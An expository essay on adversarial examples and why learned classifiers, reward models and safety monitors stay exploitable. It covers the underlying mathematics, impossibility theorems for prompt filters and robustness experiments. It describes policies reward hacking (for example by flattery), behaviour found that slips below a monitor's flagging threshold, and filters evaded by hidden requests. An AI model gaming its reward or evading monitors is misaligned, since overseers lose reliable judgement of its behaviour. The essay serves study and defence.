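# Adversarial examples and the exploitation of learned reward models and monitors: why the weakness persists

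## What adversarial examples, reward models and monitors have in common

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that a trained neural network gets wrong but a person would get right. In the standard illustration, a network labels a photograph correctly, someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and the network then gives the picture a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and nobody has eliminated it since. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that image networks still fall far short of human vision in this respect.

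Reward models and monitors show the same kind of failure as image classifiers. Developers train language models to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that stands in for human judgement, and the training can produce answers that the reward model overrates. Developers also use networks as monitors to detect bad behaviour by AI systems, and anyone who gains by escaping notice can look for behaviour that the monitor misses. A *scoring model* is any trained network whose output another process tries to raise or lower, whether it labels images, grades answers or detects misconduct.

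### The discovery and the definition

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2004 on getting spam past a filter. The modern field started with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The optimiser kept finding changes that people could hardly see. In one set of ordinary photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich".

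Two of their checks made this hard to dismiss as a quirk. Images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or trained on a separate half of the data. Random noise was much less effective: the network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise left them barely readable, but it got none of the adversarial images right, though their distortion was far smaller. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors sit in "pockets" of the input space that are too improbable to turn up in a test set, yet so densely scattered that nearly every image is close to one.

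The definition now in use is short. Let *x* be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, let *c\** be its correct class, and let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the network gives to class *c*. A change δ produces an adversarial example if

argmax*₍c₎* *p*(*c* | *x* + δ) ≠ *c\** and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change that the attack may make, measured in a stated norm. Salvatore and colleagues use the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, and the attack may change each number by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale. Besides limiting the attacker, the budget keeps the picture looking the same to a person, so the correct label doesn't change and nobody has to judge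 the altered picture again.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes projected gradient descent, the standard method of searching for adversarial examples. The search starts from a random point inside the allowed box around the image. In each round, it computes which direction of change in each pixel value would increase the network's loss (its training error on this image), moves every value a small step in that direction, and pulls any value that has left the box back inside. Durgule uses twenty rounds.

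*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images for which no harmful δ exists within the budget. Nobody can try every point in a box with 3,072 dimensions, so researchers report the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack they have tried. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. One standard network that Salvatore and colleagues measured gets 94.78% of ordinary test images right but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

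An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. *Adversarial training* means training a network on inputs found by searching for failures of its current version. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated size alters the network's output. A certificate gives a lower bound on the network's robustness, while failed attacks give only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

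### Reward models, and training against them

People find it hard to write down what makes an answer good but much easier to say which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process after pretraining, which also includes imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

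A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual way of getting its training data: people see two outputs for the same prompt and select the better one. To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. If the scores of two answers are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 points means a preference about 88% of the time. Training then minimises the average of

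−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))

over all the recorded pairs, in which *y*_w is the answer that won and *y*_l the one that lost.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, since adding ten to every score fits the data equally well. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no level that means "acceptable". The comparisons also determine scores only for answers like those people compared. For any other answer the network extrapolates, and the data do not guarantee anything about the resulting score.

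The language model in training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective in one line: choose the policy π that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected reward less a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the one from which training started. The weight β sets how strict the penalty is. *KL divergence* is the average, over the outputs that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of its probability for that output divided by the old policy's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the starting policy gave a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the trained policy gives it every time. The divergence on that prompt is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. A budget of seven nats sounds tight, but it is enough to make a one-in-a-thousand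 answer the only answer.

*Best-of-n* sampling optimizes against a reward model without any training, by drawing *n* answers from a policy and keeping the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats this as sampling from a new policy, which drifts further from the old one as *n* grows. Researchers commonly put the drift at log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 1.8 nats for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. The same paper shows that this formula is inexact, and that the gap can grow without limit for a model with only two possible outputs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) therefore uses it as an upper bound. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds the bound nearly exact for real language models, which spread their probability over a vast number of responses.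 It also proves that the reward model ranks the kept answer above a single fresh draw with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), or 94% for *n* = 16, though people may not agree with that ranking.

The *proxy reward* is the score that the process optimises, and the *true reward* is the quality that score is meant to represent. Because nobody can measure the true reward directly, many experiments use a larger "gold" reward model in its place. *Over-optimisation* is the regime in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without the quality it is meant to represent. Lambert attributes the risk to the reward signal being "at best a proxy objective", which is why RLHF needs something like the KL penalty.

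### Monitors

A *monitor* is a model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags bad behaviour. Some monitors read the system's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. One example of a monitor is the detector in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which reads the record of work by an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) to check whether the agent earned its score by a reward hack.

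Most monitors give each case a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also raises the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. A monitor that flags everything catches every harmful case but is useless, so a catch rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

Monitors are trained networks too, so a search can target them. Rando and colleagues point out that this complicates research on language models, where a second model often judges whether an attack succeeded. An attack that also fools the judge will be recorded as a failure.

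### One search in three settings

In each setting, some process searches the allowed inputs for the one with the highest score from the scoring model, or the lowest when the aim is to look innocent. An input's score is its real merit plus the model's error on it. A search for high scores favours inputs where either part is large, and it cannot distinguish merit from error.

| Scoring model | Who or what searches | What limits the search | What counts as an error |
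|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | An attacker | The perturbation budget ε | A wrong label on an image that still looks the same to a person |
| Reward model | The training algorithm, or best-of-n | A KL budget, or the number of draws | A high score for an answer that careful people would not rate highly |
| Monitor | A user, or a policy in training | The number of queries or of training steps | Bad behaviour that falls below the flagging threshold |

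The rows are not equally well defined. For classifiers, ε determines both what the attacker may do and what the right answer is. A KL budget only limits how far the policy moves. An answer well within the budget can be good or bad, and someone has to check which. With a monitor, even the meaning of "bad" may be disputed. Rando and colleagues raise this problem about the whole field's move from images to language models, where "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker can enter any text. They add that even for images, withstanding every change within ε is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The classifier results are therefore the cleanest evidence available, but they cover the narrowest version of the problem. I would not expect their percentages to carry over to reward models, though the structure of the search does.

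A reward model can be exploited without anyone intending it. At each step, reinforcement learning samples some answers, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model overrates flattery, for example, flattering answers score a little above the rest and become a little more common, so the next batch contains more of them and more variations on them. No part of this loop needs to represent the reward model's mistake or have a goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* makes this point about a model that has learned to agree with whatever it is asked: "The training signal itself acts as the adversary." Reinforcement learning is also effective at finding such errors with only the score as feedback. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a class of odd inputs fooled a reward model about 1% of the time before optimisation and every time after it.

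### Why a search finds what a test misses

A system can pass thousands of test cases and still fail nearly every time something searches for a failure. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an explanation that requires only multiplication.

The simplest scoring model is a weighted sum of its inputs. In this example, it has *n* = 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Each input may change by at most ε = 8/255, about 0.031. An attacker who knows the weights raises each input whose weight is positive and lowers each input whose weight is negative. Each change adds only 0.1 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0031 to the score, but all 3,072 together raise it by about 9.6.

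Suppose every input changes by the same amount, but a separate coin toss decides the direction of each change. Each input still shifts the score by 0.0031, but about half of the shifts are upward and half downward, so they nearly cancel. The total is typically √3,072 ≈ 55 times a single shift, or about 0.17. In general, the aligned change shifts the score by ε·*m*·*n*, where ε is the size of the change to each input, *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. With weights of equal size, the random change typically shifts the score by about ε·*m*·√*n*, which is smaller by a factor of √*n*.

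Suppose the classifier changes its answer once the score has moved by 1. Random changes that use the full budget would cause that about once in 200 million tries. A tester who added noise to a million pictures would very likely see no failures and might reasonably call the system stable. An attacker needs only about a tenth of the budget, which is less than one brightness step per value. For pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger networks, the ratio rises from 55 to 388.

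The square root also appears outside this toy example. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs and finds it at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to a worst-case change. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that noise in a random direction must be about √*d* times as large as the worst-case change before it flips a label, where *d* is the number of inputs. Their proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose decision boundary (the surface between one label and the next) curves only gently. I find another of their results more worrying. An attacker confined to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the worst-case size, however large *d* is, so even a severely restricted search does far better than noise.

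All this is proved only for models that are linear or nearly so, whereas deep networks are built to be nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the sum above still approximately holds for deep networks, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. This is the *linearity hypothesis*. It suggested a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε set to 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits readable, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9% against the same attack. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel in the sum.

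A linear score also has no upper limit, so it can keep growing as inputs move further from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one of their digit networks classified 98% of images of pure noise as digits with high confidence. This hardly matters for a classifier when ε is small, because the attacker has to stay near a real picture. With a reward model, the only constraint is the KL penalty.

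The hypothesis is less well supported for deep networks. Many modern networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space, with a kink at every border between regions, and the original argument assumes that a picture and its altered version lie in much the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. This contradicts the assumption, but the arithmetic for linear models still holds. The success of the one-step attack also remains to be explained, since a path can cross many kinks and still climb steadily. Rival explanations have accumulated, including that networks rely on patterns in the data that are predictive but fragile. Research continues on how general the weakness is, in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial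 Perturbations* (2026).

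## Mathematical results on whether classifiers can be robust

The square-root argument covers only models that are linear or close to it. Since 2018, researchers have looked for limits that hold for every classifier, whatever its architecture or training. They have found several, but each depends on an assumption about the data or the defender's resources. Most of the disagreement is over whether these assumptions hold for real photographs and prompts.

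### Concentration of measure

On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. Because of this effect, called *concentration of measure*, a small region of errors can lie close to almost every point.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied adversarial examples on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent still found errors when the search was confined to the starting point's sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 such points were 1.25 apart.

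Their theorem limits this distance for every possible model. If a model classifies a share *p* of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, that is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Cutting the errors to one in 10 million increases the distance only to 0.23.

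The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest boundary for their area. A round cap at one pole is the error region that stays farthest from the other points for a given area. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√*n*, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface starts only 2.33/√*n* above the equator. Almost all other points also lie within a few multiples of 1/√*n* of the equator, so they are close to the cap, and they would be even closer to an error region of the same area with any other shape.

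The theorem applies only if the model makes some errors, and on this task a model can make none. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, on an unlimited supply of points, and it had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although well over half of its 500 coefficients were wrong. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random point, but a search for errors can pick a point along the worst axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to build a robust classifier for the same data.

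Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument to images, which they treat as points in a cube with sides from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let *U* be the highest density of that class's images, where an even spread over the cube has density 1. With probability at least

1 − *U* · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε),

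a random image of the class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a point that the classifier puts in another class. If the images are spread evenly, a distance of 1 is enough for 99.97% of them. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, two random points are typically about 22.6 apart, so this would be a severe limit.

Photographs are far from evenly spread, however. If the images of a class used only half of the range of each pixel value and were spread evenly within it, *U* would be 2^3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 18.4. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are also strongly correlated, which concentrates the images much further. If the images lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, *U* is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every image makes the density finite, but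 *U* would still be enormous. They also show that the theorem guarantees little under the usual budget, which limits the change to each pixel value separately, and that a better proof could not improve this much.

High dimension alone doesn't make image classifiers easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of *b* × *b* identical pixels. They proved that the change needed to fool every classifier then grows by a factor of *b*. The picture's Euclidean length grows by the same factor, so the change needed stays the same relative to that length. In their experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to fool than networks trained on digits enlarged to almost the same number of dimensions, which the researchers attribute to the greater complexity of the photographs.

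*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the density assumption with an assumption about how images are generated. It assumes that a smooth function, the generator, turns a list of *d* random numbers into an image. Small changes to the list then produce small changes to the image, and concentration of measure applies to the list. If the generator preserves distances and no class covers more than half of the images, at least 83% of images lie within a distance of 2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. A typical image has length √*d*, so a change of 2 is about 20% of the image's length for *d* = 100 and about 45% for *d* = 20. The 45% figure may be more realistic, since Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of one class vary along only about 20 dimensions.

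The most general version is in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018), which shows that attacks can be unavoidable in any concentrated input space. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an attacker can find them in polynomial time if the error rate isn't negligible. Neither result shows that photographs are concentrated. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that the concentration argument fails if natural images lie far from the boundaries of their class regions.

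Measurements suggest that today's networks fail long before they reach these limits. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change of 10% of an image's norm is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Changes of 0.02% were enough for a standard network, and 0.2% for one with adversarial training. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for handwritten digits that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.6 from an image. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

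### The trade-off with accuracy

Even where a robust classifier exists, it may have to give up some ordinary accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves this for a simple task. The label *y* is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each of *d* weak features equals η*y* plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time.

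An attacker who may change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can shift each weak feature from an average of η*y* to −η*y*. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, while the strong feature has barely moved. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attack is at most

δ*p*/(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

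The proof mostly consists of counting cases. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of cases, and a classifier with an overall error rate of only 1% must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those. The attack reverses the weak features in the other 95% of cases, where the strong feature is correct, so they look like the contradictory cases. The classifier therefore follows the weak features there too and is right at most a fifth of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The accuracy is lower if some of the classifier's original errors fall outside the 5%.

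The conflict exists because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. As *p* approaches 1, the bound rises above 100% and no longer rules anything out, so the theorem doesn't settle whether photographs contain robust features reliable enough to avoid this conflict. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, adversarial training increased robustness about tenfold but raised the error rate from 3.9% to 16.0%. That fits the theorem, but the loss of accuracy could also come from too little data, which may be easier to fix.

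### The cost in data, parameters and computing time

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. The two classes are clouds of points around centres θ and −θ in *d* dimensions. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to *d*^(1/4). Without an attacker, one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows as ε²√*d*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

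The square root follows from a short calculation. The learner can use its one example, multiplied by the label, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new point, the *d* small contributions from θ add up to a signal of about *d*, while most of the noise cancels. But each weight also contains noise of typical size σ, so an attacker who pushes every coordinate in the worst direction shifts the score by about εσ*d*. Averaging *k* examples reduces the noise in each weight to about σ/√*k*, which reduces the shift to about εσ*d*/√*k*. The signal therefore exceeds the shift only when *k* is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√*d* because σ² is proportional to √*d*.

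The number of extra examples needed for robustness grows with dimension but is not prohibitive, and it depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied noisy points around the corners of a cube, where each coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but they need no extra examples if the learner first rounds each coordinate of the input to +1 or −1.

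Robustness may also require larger networks. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider a model with *m* parameters that fits the noisy labels of *n* inputs, each with *d* dimensions, with error below the noise level. They prove that its Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, must be at least about √(*nd*/*m*). About *n* parameters are enough to memorise the labels, but *L* is then at least about √*d*. A smooth fit, in which *L* does not grow with the dimension, needs about *nd* parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 dimensions each, so a smooth fit would need about 154 million parameters, several times as many as in the networks that researchers usually train on it.

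The proof again uses concentration of measure. If a function has Lipschitz constant *L*, its values at nearly all data points stay within about *L*/√*d* of their average, so it can barely fit random noise in the labels. Ignoring constants, the chance that it fits *n* noisy labels is about e^(−*nd*/*L*²), and a family with *m* parameters contains about e^*m* noticeably different functions. For one of them to be likely to fit all *n* labels, *m* must be at least about *nd*/*L*².

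The law gives only a necessary condition, so a large network can still be fragile. It also assumes noisy labels and concentrated data. It doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, or to data with few real degrees of freedom, for which the relevant *d* may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

Even with enough data and parameters, a learner might need too much computing time to find a robust classifier. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. They also constructed a task where a simple linear classifier is accurate but fragile, and where no efficient method in the *statistical query* model can find a robust classifier, although one exists. In this model, which covers many standard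 training methods, the learner sees only averages over the data. The task is artificial, however, and nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs is hard in the same way.

### What theorems about filters prove

Developers of language models often use filters, which are classifiers that block harmful prompts or answers. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof is by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives it in full, and the final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The theorem in that article is considerably narrower than the announcement.

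Vassilev defines a checker as a procedure that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He proves that for every checker there is a true statement about blocked prompts that it will never accept. His proof uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a prompt that the policy forbids. If a checker could confirm this for some prompt, a short program could try all prompts and proofs in turn and print the first prompt that the checker confirms. That program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code. For *n* = 1,000,000, storing the number takes 20 bits, so if the rest of the code is well under a million bits, the program is shorter than *n* and its output contradicts the statement that the checker confirmed.

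This is a version of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether *x* is harmful. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow. A filter that blocks every prompt is finite, and no attack gets past it. The same is true of a filter that accepts only a fixed list of harmless questions. Both are nearly useless, so a meaningful impossibility theorem would have to require that the filter let ordinary users through, and Vassilev's doesn't. His version for prompts of limited length uses the same statement about program length. In that setting, a complete list of forbidden prompts would be a perfect filter, although nobody could write it out. NIST's advice to test constantly, update regularly and plan for quick recovery is sensible, but experience with attacks supports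 it more than this theorem does.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that submits code and a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run it. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program performs a forbidden action by running it until the action happens, but no checkable set of rules can approve all safe programs and no unsafe ones. One counterexample is a program that looks for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Rules that never approve an unsafe program can't certify this one, so it never performs the action and is therefore safe.

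The question can be answered if the program has a time limit, but in the worst case a checker that is always right must spend about as long as running the program for the full limit. Pérez-Acle states that the result gives no probability of harm and does not imply that deployed agents fail. In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were rare. The theorem rules out only a gatekeeper that is both always right and never too strict. A gatekeeper can still refuse whatever it cannot certify, or run the code in a sandbox and stop it before a forbidden action.

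Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, require a useful filter to accept harmless prompts with high probability. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can seal quickly but that take a long computation to open, so the model has time to read the hidden request and the filter does not. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a weaker cryptographic assumption is enough, and the result covers every filter that runs in polynomial time.

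Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers. It holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model, but only in a setting where the harm in an answer is itself hard to detect. All these theorems establish that some model defeats the filter, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may be contrived. An ordinary language model that nobody designed to open sealed messages might be much easier to protect. Their main theorem also doesn't cover a filter that matches the model's computing time or can examine the model's internals. But they point out that a filter as capable as the model raises the question of who checks the filter. Such a filter also removes much of the reason for using one that needs little computation.

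### Human vision as a counterexample

People classify photographs accurately, and the tiny changes that defeat neural networks rarely mislead them. A theorem that every classifier of natural images is fragile would also apply to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision is robust, a smooth generator with many random inputs cannot be a correct model of natural images.

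Human robustness is hard to measure. An attack on a network uses the gradient of its loss, and nobody can compute one for a brain, so experimenters have had to use networks to design changes to images, then show the changed images to people. Salvatore and colleagues hedge their comparison with human vision, adding that the changes that fool networks at least don't fool people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool several networks at once and showed each picture to people for less than a tenth of a second. People chose the attacker's intended class more often than they did with control images, though the short exposure left the brain little time for a second look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine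 perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. This bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than confidently giving a wrong label.

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found much larger effects. Image changes designed on adversarially trained networks often altered which object people reported seeing, while changes of similar overall size designed on standard networks barely affected their answers. Human vision evidently has weak directions too. Networks that resemble it more closely are more useful for finding them, and a stronger search might find more.

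On present evidence, human vision counts strongly against the claim that every accurate classifier of photographs must fail under changes that people can hardly see. It is much weaker evidence against the theorems that robustness requires more data or computation, because evolution and years of visual experience may have supplied both. It also applies only to perception, and nobody has comparable evidence that people can reliably judge long arguments or computer programs chosen to deceive them. Reward models and monitors increasingly have to make judgements of that kind.

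## Experiments on why trained networks have adversarial examples

Trained networks fail under far smaller changes than the theorems on high-dimensional data can explain, so the data, the networks or the training must account for the difference. Researchers have altered each of these and measured the effect on robustness. Besides the linearity hypothesis, three explanations have received the most direct tests: fragile patterns in the data, the way networks store features, and the size of the region of image space that a network assigns to a class.

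### Fragile patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and *f* scaled to an average of zero, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. Standard training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns both robust and non-robust features.

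They work this out for a classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points, centred at +μ and −μ. If the coordinates are independent, the best linear rule gives coordinate *i* a weight proportional to μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of its noise. Suppose one coordinate has μ = 1 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.01. Their weights are then 1 and 200. The first coordinate alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and the second 98%. The centre of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 200 × 0.02 = 5. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.04 reduces the score by 8 and flips the label, while the same change to the first reduces it by only 0.04. The most accurate rule is therefore easiest to attack through its most informative coordinate.

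To test the idea on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training. Its last hidden layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, which the final layer uses to classify the picture. For each training picture, they drew a second picture at random and altered it with 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until the hidden layer gave nearly the same numbers for both. They then gave the altered picture the first picture's label. Because the second picture was chosen at random, any non-robust features left in it were unrelated to that label, so only the features that the robust network used could predict it. They trained a new network on the altered pictures in the standard way and tested it on unaltered photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network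 in place of the robust one.

| Training pictures | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" dataset | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control dataset | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

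The budgets here limit the Euclidean length of the change, and 0.5 is enough to move every value in the picture by about 2.3 brightness steps. Standard training on the robust dataset gave some robustness, so the training method can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. But it recovered less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gives at ε = 0.5, and the gap widens under a larger budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication that allowed changes of up to 8/255 per value. The network trained on a robust dataset kept 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one.

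They traced the loss to the return of fragile features. When they repeated the procedure with the new network as the source, the resulting pictures looked like those from a standard network. They argue that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network uses, because a network can build a robust-looking feature out of many fragile ones.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The stronger evidence comes from a second dataset, in which nearly every label looks wrong. For each photograph, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class, at random or by a fixed shift that relabelled every cat as "deer" and every dog as "frog". They then applied a small change, of length at most 0.5, chosen to make a standard network put the photograph in the new class. They gave each altered photograph its new label, trained a fresh network on these pairs, and tested it on unaltered photographs with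 their correct labels.

The fresh network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly after training on random classes and 43.7% after training on shifted ones. Guessing would give 10%. On a set of larger photographs in nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

A person who studied the shifted dataset would learn to call cats deer and would get every test picture wrong. Only the small change connects a picture with its new label. Training on these pictures helped the fresh network on the test, so the changes must include patterns that also occur in untouched photographs of the new class. If the changes were arbitrary quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped, because ordinary photographs don't contain them.

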